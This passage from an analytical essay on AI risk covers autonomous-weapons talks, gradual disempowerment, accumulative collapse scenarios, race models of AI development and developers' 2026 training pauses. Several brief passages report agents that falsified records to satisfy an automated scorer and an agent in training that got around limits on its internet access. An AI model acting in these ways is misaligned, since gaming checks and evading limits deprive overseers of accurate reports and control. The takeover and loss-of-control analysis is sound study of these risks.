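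Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a state had kept its promise. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with a 1987 treaty under which the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No similar measurement can show whether a weapon's software waits for human approval, and its owner could change the software after the inspectors left. Private companies also develop much of the technology, which may change faster than diplomats can write a treaty. Even nuclear arms control is weakening. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

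Talks on autonomous weapons have made little progress. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call in the UN General Assembly to negotiate binding rules, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The next month, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to review the treaty. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules.

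On 21 November, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without deciding whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while campaigners called it another delay after more than a decade of talks. Both descriptions are fair, because the members agreed for the first time to prepare a text, but that text may not be binding. The Ukrainian report *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (LB.ua, 2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept new rules. Ukraine depends on drones to defend itself, so its position suggests that military pressure doesn't always make a government reject limits.

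Anthropic has had even less success in setting its own limits on military use. In July 2025, it signed a $200 million contract with the American defence department. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and in early 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

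In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version of this designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another version, based on a different law. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the law depended on what the company did, not why.

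The ruling lets the department treat a supplier's safety restrictions as a security risk, which gives other suppliers a reason not to impose any. It doesn't order anyone to build an autonomous weapon, and the rest of the government may still buy Anthropic's products. Anthropic's own position may also change. The company says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that will become harder to sustain as its models improve.

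## Could people lose control gradually, without any attack?

Armies let machines act alone because they fear losing a war. In peacetime, companies, courts and ministries might hand even more over to machines because they cost less than staff. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human control as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, without any coordinated seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the idea in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), first released that January. One of them, David Krueger, had also helped define prepotence.

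### Why it matters that institutions need people

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they cannot run without people's labour, spending, judgement and consent.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all of these roles.
3. Companies and governments will adopt the substitutes.
4. As institutions come to need people less, they will drift away from what people want.
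5. Drift in the economy, culture or the state will make it harder for people to correct the others.
6. The loss of influence will eventually become worldwide and permanent.

A bakery makes bread that people like because they pay for it, and treats its bakers tolerably because they could work somewhere else. The owner doesn't have to care about any of them. Similarly, a government has a practical reason to keep its people healthy and educated, since they pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. People also have direct controls, such as votes, lawsuits and shares. Hardly anyone would deny the first premise if it is only that institutions serve people partly because they need them. But if votes and property rights were enough by themselves to keep institutions serving people, it would matter much less that people had stopped being useful.

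Only the second premise requires much of the AI, which must be more competitive than people but need not be more intelligent. An AI system that does an accountant's work slightly worse than she does, at a hundredth of the price, may still replace her. But AI would have to replace human labor almost completely. If AI did nine tenths of a hospital's work and nurses did the rest, the hospital could not open without the nurses, and it could afford to pay them well from its savings. People would keep some bargaining power as long as the economy needed them for even one essential task, and at present it needs them for most physical work. The argument therefore requires something close to AGI with capable robots, but not superintelligence.

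The third premise holds if institutions that refuse to automate lose out to those that don't.

None of the premises requires an AI system that seeks power. A bank's lending system could follow the bank's instructions perfectly, and a ministry's benefits system could follow the ministry's, while ordinary people lost every means of influencing either institution. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also says this could happen even if developers prevent AI systems from scheming. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists three ways Bales thinks people might be disempowered: AI systems could dominate them, weaken their ability to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Only domination requires AI systems to actively exercise power over people.

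The fifth premise is the reason a small drift might grow. A company that gets rich by automating can pay for lobbyists and for media that praise automation, and voters who hear little else may ask for more automation.

AI could also change culture by helping ideas survive even when they ruin the people who hold them. In the past, such ideas tended to die out. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex and marriage, had several thousand American members in the mid-19th century and now have only a few. If AI systems produced most stories, sermons and speeches and also kept the economy running, an idea could spread widely even if it left its believers unable to look after themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post about the paper, accepts this point.

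But people would still choose what to read and watch. One reader of the paper pointed out that the French court tolerated Voltaire's hostile opinions because no defender of the aristocracy was nearly as witty. AI would make wit easy to produce, so a small group that wanted people to stay in charge could make work as entertaining as anyone else's, and audiences might prefer it. This protection would last only as long as audiences still wanted to be in charge.

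### A state that no longer lives on wages

A hypothetical state raises 60% of its revenue from wages, through income tax and social insurance, compared with an average of about half in rich countries. Thirty years later, AI does almost all the work and wages supply only 5% of the state's revenue. Five companies that run the AI systems supply 80% in equal shares, and other taxes supply the remaining 15%.

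| Threat to the government | Annual revenue at stake before | Annual revenue at stake after |
|---|---|---|
| All workers strike for a month | 5% | 0.4% |
| A tenth of workers emigrate | 6% | 0.5% |
| One of the five AI companies leaves | Does not apply | 16% |

One company's departure would now cost the government 32 times as much as the loss of a tenth of the workforce. The change is also larger than the table shows, because a general strike used to stop the trains and empty the shops, but machines now keep working through one.

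The government also has less reason to invest in its people. Suppose a year of school costs $10,000 and used to raise a pupil's lifetime earnings by $50,000. A 30% tax on those earnings brought in $15,000, so the government got back more than it spent. If a year of school now adds only $2,000 to lifetime earnings, the tax brings in $600, and a finance minister who looked only at the budget would close the school. Meanwhile most people live on payments from the state, so the government can withhold nearly everything they need, and they have very little to withhold in return.

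None of this forces the government to neglect anyone. Each citizen still has one vote, and the state may be far richer than before. If its revenue had grown fivefold, it could pay everyone a generous pension with a small share of its budget.

Oil states provide a rough test, because they too can fund themselves without relying on their people's work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. A decade later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries over much longer periods and found that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and remains one. A country with strong institutions might therefore stay democratic after losing its wage taxes, especially if it prepared. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, officials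 and engineers, while the invented state would need hardly any.

### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

In gradual disempowerment, society keeps functioning while people lose their say in it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another route, "accumulative" existential risk, in which many smaller AI harms compound and weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. She contrasts this with "decisive" risk, in which one extremely powerful system causes a sudden catastrophe.

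She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040 that she calls the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its troubles: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as the person responds, until public debate becomes almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

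Civilisation survives all of this until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Seemingly minor faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications now worsen the crisis. Governments can't organise a joint response, partly because people don't trust them after years of disinformation. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and society may never recover.

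In this scenario, many unrelated AI systems each damage one part of society, and the damage spreads because the parts depend on each other. For instance, distrust makes a blackout harder to manage, and a badly managed blackout creates more distrust. None of the systems has to be superintelligent or have goals of its own.

Slow damage of this kind can matter a great deal even if nobody notices it from year to year. Suppose a severe shock comes once a decade, and a healthy society has a 1% chance of collapsing each time. It has about a 90% chance of surviving a century. If slow damage raises the chance of collapse to 20% per shock, the chance of surviving the century falls to about 11%. These figures are invented, but they show why Kasirzadeh wants regulators to track how harms combine as well as how bad each one is.

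*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats gradual and accumulative loss of control as a single risk, but a shock could have opposite effects in the two cases. The blackout that causes the final collapse of Kasirzadeh's weakened society might give people in the invented state some of their bargaining power back, if they could still do the machines' work.

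Her scenario is weakest at the end, where the collapse becomes permanent. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future for good. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and daily life everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread across the world, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic also showed how fast a connected world can recover, since the world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and was larger in 2021 than before the pandemic.

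Real blackouts have also done less damage than the one Kasirzadeh describes. After the attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015, technicians restored power within about six hours, largely by operating switches by hand. On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. Engineers restored most of it within a day, and people stayed mostly calm. None of these countries was nearly as weak as the society in her scenario, so these cases can't refute her. They suggest that a society would have to become much weaker before a blackout could destroy it, and that losing the ability to work the switches by hand would be a serious warning sign.

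Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker version of her idea, accumulative *catastrophic* risk, which fits the evidence better. AI systems far below the human level overall could plausibly make a global catastrophe more likely by weakening many institutions at once. But in her scenario she does not explain why the survivors could not rebuild, which she would need to do to show that the outcome is existential.

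### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and his colleagues leave out most of what societies do when a new technology hurts them. His main complaint is that they include feedback that reinforces a change, as when a rich company buys influence and uses it to get richer, but not feedback that opposes it, as when workers who lose their jobs elect a government that restricts automation. As a result, he says, the societies they describe slide towards disaster with almost no opposition.

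Jedlička expects much more conflict. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed the machines that threatened their trade in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Resistance to AI has already begun, with hunger strikes outside AI companies, attempts to corrupt training data, and a 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička notes that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites could. He expects other people to defend AI because they earn their living from it or have become attached to AI companions. He imagines politics dividing between these "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

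He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and social insurance, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States mostly leaves AI companies alone.

Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. People who expect machines to take over may ban them, or rush to build them first, long before the machines are capable of taking over. Jedlička calls the resulting break in society a "social singularity", as opposed to the technological singularity, when AI progress is supposed to escape human control. The paper on gradual disempowerment might itself help prevent what it describes.

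His complaint about feedback is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots, wars, partial recoveries and citizens who resist surveillance. But in her account, resistance makes matters worse because the government responds by watching people more closely. Kulveit and colleagues also touch on revolt, but according to Jedlička they assume that security forces with AI would contain it. A fairer complaint is that neither account explains when resistance would succeed.

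Resistance to machines has had mixed results. The Luddites failed to stop machines from spreading, and the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Swing Riots were more successful. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who wrote the standard history of the riots, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The screenwriters won because the studios still needed scripts and could not yet get good ones from a machine.

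This suggests that timing matters more than courage. In the invented state, a month's strike would cost the government 5% of its annual revenue at the start and less than half a percent at the end. By the time life became uncomfortable enough to give people a good reason to resist, they would have much less power to do so. Jedlička's objection is therefore convincing about the early stages but weaker about the later ones. All his examples also come from times when employers and armies depended on people.

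Jedlička concedes that earlier societies may have been lucky, that people could still lose control permanently, and that a failed uprising might strengthen the system it attacked. Events might also follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. He offers no method for telling which of the many futures he describes is likely. He gives good reasons to doubt that a decline would be smooth, but a violent decline would also be worrying.

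### Ownership, votes and good advice

People who stopped working might still own shares in AI companies and receive the profits, and AI advisers could help even inexperienced investors manage their money. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that the convincing versions of the argument for gradual loss of control rely either on misaligned AI or on a few people gathering power over the rest. Without one of these, it is hard to see how the owners would lose control of their property.

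David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, answered with historical examples in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the enormous wealth that industry created. Kings once had absolute power but became figureheads. The British tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it.

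A commenter objected that the kings are a poor example because they did not lose their power gradually or peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled an invasion in 1688. That looks more like a takeover, which gradual disempowerment is supposed not to require. The aristocrats are a better comparison, since they became less important without anyone having to seize their estates. But other people replaced them, so even their decline doesn't show how humanity as a whole could lose power to AI systems it owns.

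Owners might give up control willingly. A rich man might agree to give an AI system full control of his company after his death if it made him richer while he lived. If many owners made the same bargain, more and more of the economy would have no human owner. The law already allows companies to have no individual owner. A Dutch foundation owns the largest group of IKEA shops, for example, though people still run the foundation.

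Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but she couldn't if nobody needed her work. The poorer half of humanity holds about 2% of the world's wealth, so even perfectly secure property rights would leave billions dependent on a small class of owners. Ownership is therefore a fairly good answer to the claim that nobody would be in control, but a bad one to the worry that most people would lose control.

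Votes don't depend on wealth or usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are among the most powerful groups in many democracies because they are numerous and turn out to vote. This is a serious problem for the first premise, since it shows that people can keep political influence for decades after employers stop needing them. But pensioners have working relatives who care about them, and their governments depend on other people's work. Nobody knows how a democracy would behave if almost everyone in it were in the pensioners' position and machines did the policing.

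For people to stay in control, their votes also have to change what the government does. If an AI system drafts the laws, predicts their effects and carries them out, ministers may approve laws they can't assess, and a new government would inherit the same system.

Good AI advisers might help people keep control. If AI systems did what their users wanted, a voter could ask hers what a law would lead to and what she could do about it, and it would warn her if things were heading towards gradual disempowerment. Many alignment researchers find this persuasive. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a defence of the gradual disempowerment argument, describes leaving the problem to future aligned AI as one of several ways people avoid facing it. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete,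 plausible plan for stopping the process.

People could gradually lose control even if AI systems gave honest advice, because most powerful systems would work for institutions. A government's AI might be loyal to the state rather than to any citizen or minister, and a company's AI to the company. Good advice also doesn't make people act together. A million people might each learn from an honest adviser that they would eventually lose their influence through automation, but also, correctly, that refusing on their own to use AI would only make them poorer.

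People may also prefer bad advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting users' view of reality, replacing their values or leading them to act against those values. It found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects. Following an AI system's advice was not a problem in itself. The study links these patterns to gradual disempowerment through teams of people and AI assistants. It predicts that people will compete with such teams before they compete with AI alone. These teams might win most of the business by working faster, even if their work fitted human values less well.

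*Reframing AI Loss of Control* is more hopeful, arguing that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about even without directly controlling AI systems. Airline passengers, for instance, don't fly the plane, but they choose where to go and can book with another airline next time. On this view, advisers, shares and votes could together give people enough control, even if each is weak, as long as people could still change course.

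### Could people take control back?

Under the definition Sienicki and Sienicki use, disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Gradual disempowerment could remain reversible for a long time, because nobody would be fighting to keep people out of power and obedient machines would return control if the right people asked. But those people might not want to ask. Shareholders might lose money, a minister might fear a blackout, and citizens might lose payments they live on. People might also have lost the skills they would need to take back control.

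The loss of control would also have to happen nearly everywhere. If ten blocs of countries each had an independent 80% chance of losing control gradually, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 11%. A single bloc that kept people in charge could show the others how and send them engineers. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless expect the loss to be global. That would require the blocs to influence each other strongly, for example if any country that kept people in charge fell behind economically.

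They add that the process could plausibly end in extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to flourish. The world has roughly 6,000 square metres of farmland per person. If solar farms yield about 10 watts per square metre, that land could supply 60 kilowatts, enough for some 60 leading AI chips. If those chips earned more than a person could pay for food, the landowner would have a reason to stop growing it. But for this to kill everyone, every government would have to let its people starve because they were outbid for land, and people would have to be unable to stop it. That is much less plausible than a world in which machines make most decisions and people live comfortably.

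80,000 Hours reports disagreement about how serious the problem is and says it is unclear what anyone could do about it. Some defenders of the idea argue more modestly that partial disempowerment matters because it would make a hostile takeover or a coup easier. This seems the safest conclusion, because a society that had put machines in charge of its police, payments and power stations would have much less to defend itself with, even if it could still, in principle, take back control.

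### Jobs and adoption in 2026

The share of American firms that tell the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that pace, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years.

The increase fits the third premise, that firms will adopt AI, but a firm that uses AI may still need its staff just as much. A plumber who uses a chatbot to write invoices and a company that has automated its whole customer service department both count as users. The figure also doesn't measure who makes the decisions.

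The evidence on work is more direct. In August 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen showed from payroll records that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. *No Widespread Displacement*, an update a year later, put these young workers' employment 19% below that of their peers.

A gap of 19% doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. The gap would be the same if employment in the exposed jobs fell from 100 to 95 while their peers' employment rose from 100 to 117. Other causes could contribute, such as higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom after the pandemic. The argument would eventually require widespread displacement, and the economists found none, as the update's title says.

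Still, a shortage of jobs for beginners could matter more for human control than the number of lost jobs would lead us to expect. Young accountants and programmers learn to spot mistakes by doing routine work. A company that gives this work to AI may save money now but find in twenty years that nobody can check what its systems do.

Neither set of figures measures bargaining power. A loss of bargaining power would show up first in workers' share of national income and in the share of government revenue that comes from taxing them. In the United States, workers' share of income began to fall around 2000, long before language models existed, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

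## Does competition make these outcomes hard to avoid?

A company that keeps training beginners may lose business to one that doesn't, and an army that keeps people in charge of its weapons may lose to one that lets machines act alone. Grey and Segerie class competition only as an amplifier of other AI risks. If they are right, a reliable method of building safe AI would remove most of the danger, provided developers took the time to use it. Critch describes competition itself destroying humanity, without a rebellion, a war or a malicious user. If he is right, humanity could die out even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

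### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give the amplifier view a mathematical form. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and care slows it down. The model has four variables:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
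- **s** is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- **e** is enmity, or how much a team minds if a rival succeeds, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it would mind a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so everyone's risk depends only on the winner's safety level. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

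The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 1, a team gains as much from dropping every precaution as from moving from the lowest capability to the highest. If μ is 10, dropping precautions helps very little by comparison.

In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε.

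1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth s × e to it.
3. The expected benefit is therefore ε × s × e/μ.
4. The expected cost is ε/n, because the extra risk matters only if the team was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/n.

A team's gain from cutting corners equals its expected loss when s = μ/(ne), and at that point no team gains by changing its choice alone. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. Extra rivals don't change what a team gains by cutting corners, but they make the team less likely to win, so it worries less about what would happen if it did.

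Everyone would prefer a race in which both teams are careful. Two completely safe teams would each expect a score of 0.5, compared with 0.25 when both choose a safety level of 0.5. But if one of the completely safe teams secretly lowered its safety level to 0.8, its expected score would rise to 0.54 and the other team's would fall to 0.32. So a promise to be careful is not enough unless somebody can check it.

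Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
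| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team's lead limits how careful it can be. When enmity is 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead of its nearest rival chooses a safety level of 0.3, and a team with no lead takes no precautions.

### How much the assumptions matter

The percentages are illustrations, because nobody knows the real values of μ and e. An enmity of 1 is extreme, because it means a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster, even though its members would survive losing. Halving the enmity makes the two-team race completely safe if the teams don't know their capabilities.

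A developer may cut corners on safety even if it doesn't mind who wins, because it trusts its own AI more than its rival's. Suppose it expects its own AI to have a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's to have a 50% chance. It might reasonably let its own chance fall to 80% if that made it much more likely to finish first. If its rival thinks the same way, both will cut corners, each believing that it is making the world safer.

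The model also assumes a single race with one winner, and that the first disaster ends everything. These assumptions fit a superintelligence better than the systems involved in most of the other routes. A company with the second-best coding assistant still has customers, and a developer can repair a limited system after most failures. Developers still have an incentive to cut corners, but they take a series of smaller risks, and people can learn from the ones that go wrong.

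Finally, the model treats safety only as a disadvantage in the race. In a discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested that teams would need some safety to be effective in the real world. For example, a coding assistant that deletes its customers' files will lose to a slower one that doesn't. But customers are much less likely to punish a fault that harms strangers or appears only years later, and those are the faults that matter most for existential risk.

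### Companies that trade with one another

Critch set out his view in March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post that tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person or machine causes it. One of them goes roughly like this:

1. Companies buy software that helps managers make profitable decisions. It soon does the managers' jobs, including the chief executive's.
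2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the rest follow.
3. Automated companies in materials, construction, power and manufacturing trade more and more with each other. They become a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.
4. People enjoy cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing and find it hard to show that anyone has suffered harm.
5. People eventually realise that the companies are not looking after them, but by then the web is well defended and supplies their basic needs.
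6. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The last step follows Critch and Krueger's Human Fragility Argument. Another version of the story, in which AI replaces the engineers before the managers, ends the same way.

Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that continues regardless of which agents carry out which parts. His most obvious examples are wars and economies. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, commented (as tkgilbert) that such a process depends more on roles, such as producer and consumer, than on particular firms. If one chief executive refused to automate, a competitor would take her customers. Gilbert would predict the outcome by looking at whether the market has monopolies, unions and effective regulators.

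### Would the owners let it happen?

In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked at what point a company whose AI served its shareholders would start to act against them. He agreed that such a company would automate fully, join the production web and produce as efficiently as its rivals. But while competition explains why companies produce and invest so much, it doesn't determine who receives the proceeds. The shareholders would presumably want to spend some of the proceeds on staying alive.

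On this view, Critch's story goes wrong because of ordinary misalignment. The management software learned its goals from profitable business practices, and nobody fully understands what those goals are. If they had included the wellbeing of the software's owners, the story would have ended differently, so the remedy is to align each system with the people it works for.

Critch could reply that a company that spends money on people will grow more slowly than one that spends nothing, and will eventually lose. But the difference may be very small. Suppose one company reinvests everything and doubles in size each year, while another gives 1% of its output to people each year and grows by 99%. After ten years, the second company would be only about 5% smaller than the first, and the 1% it gave that year would be worth nearly ten times its original output. Christiano thought competition over investment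 would be harmful mainly if property rights were insecure, so that a slightly richer rival could take what it wanted.

Things that nobody owns are a harder case. Suppose each of ten companies can earn $10 billion from a process that pollutes the air, and each company that pollutes costs every company's owners, including its own, $2 billion. A loyal AI system would advise its company to pollute, because the owners would gain $8 billion whatever the other companies did. If all ten companies followed this advice, each group of owners would earn $10 billion and lose $20 billion, even though no system had disobeyed anyone.

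Whaling shows that competitors can nearly destroy a resource they all depend on, even without AI. After the Second World War, governments set a total limit on the Antarctic catch but at first did not divide it between countries, so each fleet hurried to kill as many whales as possible before the season closed. The whaling companies had good reason to preserve whales for future years, but by the time governments banned the hunting of blue whales in the 1960s, the fleets had killed nearly all of them. Dividing the catch earlier might have ended the rush, and the eventual ban helped save the species from extinction.

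Critch and Christiano therefore disagree mainly about whether people with loyal AI would cooperate well enough to protect what they share. Critch doubts that alignment with individual owners would be enough and wants researchers to work on cooperation separately. Christiano thinks alignment would solve much of the problem, since loyal systems could warn their owners and help them negotiate. Christiano seems more likely to be right about extinction, because ten groups of owners who all knew that they would suffocate would have an overwhelming reason to reach an agreement, and probably years to do it.

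An AI system loyal to shareholders has no reason to protect people who own nothing, so Critch's position is stronger in their case. Competition could plausibly impoverish or disempower most people even without misaligned AI. Killing everyone would probably require either misaligned systems or an extraordinary failure of government.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition would shape the AI systems themselves as well as the companies that use them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, takes its conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

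- Individuals differ from each other.
- They pass their characteristics on to later generations.
- Some variants spread faster than others.

Natural selection can act on AI systems as well as living things, because developers release different models, reuse old designs and data in new ones, and copy whatever sells. Even a small advantage can then matter. If one kind of AI system starts with 1% of the market, and the ratio of its share to that of all other systems grows by 20% with each generation, it will have about half the market after 25 generations.

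Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour AI agents that replace people, deceive others and gain power. He calls these traits selfish because they help a system spread at people's expense, whatever its intentions. One example in the overview is AI that helps people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to understand. People adopt this AI because it is useful, and they end up with less control.

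Lewontin's conditions show that some variants will spread but not which ones. In 2024, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich objected that AI development looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild, because people decide which systems to copy. Breeders turned wolves into dogs largely by keeping the friendly ones. If customers prefer obedient AI systems, even fierce competition could make the systems more obedient.

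Domestication is only partly reassuring, since breeders also produced pugs, which are popular even though they often have trouble breathing. Buyers can choose only among traits they can see. A system that cheats undetectably may look better than an honest one, and training may reward it for cheating. The agents that falsified records in July 2026 were trying to satisfy an automated scorer, and developers use the same kind of scorer to decide what a model should learn. Boudry and Friederich also accept that AI systems could become dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

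The selection argument therefore gives a good reason to look for harmful traits that customers don't notice or don't mind, but it doesn't establish that the most successful systems will turn against people. Hendrycks connects the loss of human control to agents that exceed human intelligence, so his conclusion doesn't automatically apply to weaker systems.

### What developers did in 2026

If competition left developers no choice, none of them would slow down while its rivals continued. If it only made slowing down harder, they would slow down less than they thought wise, mostly for short periods, and would ask for rules that applied to everyone.

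The clearest evidence for the claim came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. According to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead. This closely resembles the race model, in which the strongest team can be only as careful as its lead allows.

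Anthropic's argument might be correct, but any developer that considers itself more responsible than the others could use it, and they can't all be right. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, complained that its leaders "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

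Yet both companies stopped some of their training within months. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls. Anthropic then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its later statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, describes this as having "a real competitive cost".

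These pauses are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim, but they are weaker evidence of restraint than they may seem. Each followed an incident, whereas the race model is about precautions that developers skip before anything has gone wrong. The September pause came after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). A company whose agents attack outsiders may also face lawsuits and lose customers, so stopping could also have been in its commercial interest.

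Anthropic's decision in November is better evidence against the strong version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company voluntarily postponed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from improving its models' capabilities to safety work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay.

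Anthropic was well placed to afford the six-week delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days earlier, and that smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Amodei also said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. An extension would be more convincing than the original delay, particularly if a rival released a better model in the meantime.

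Anthropic's rule for using new models also suggests how much competition limits a company acting alone. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days to stop a model from producing its own successor without human involvement. On its own, Anthropic adopted a 14-day trial period during which it will not use a new model for research into the next one's capabilities. The two rules differ, but the voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the one Amodei would impose on everyone.

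### Can competition reward caution?

Amodei accepts that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but he thinks a "race to the top" can counteract it. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He sees a similar effect, though less often, among customers and journalists.

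If he is right, safety sometimes helps a company win, which contradicts the race model. His evidence is his own experience of recruitment, and he has an obvious interest in believing that his company improves its rivals. Still, the mechanism is plausible while skilled researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. The effect would weaken if AI systems replaced most of them.

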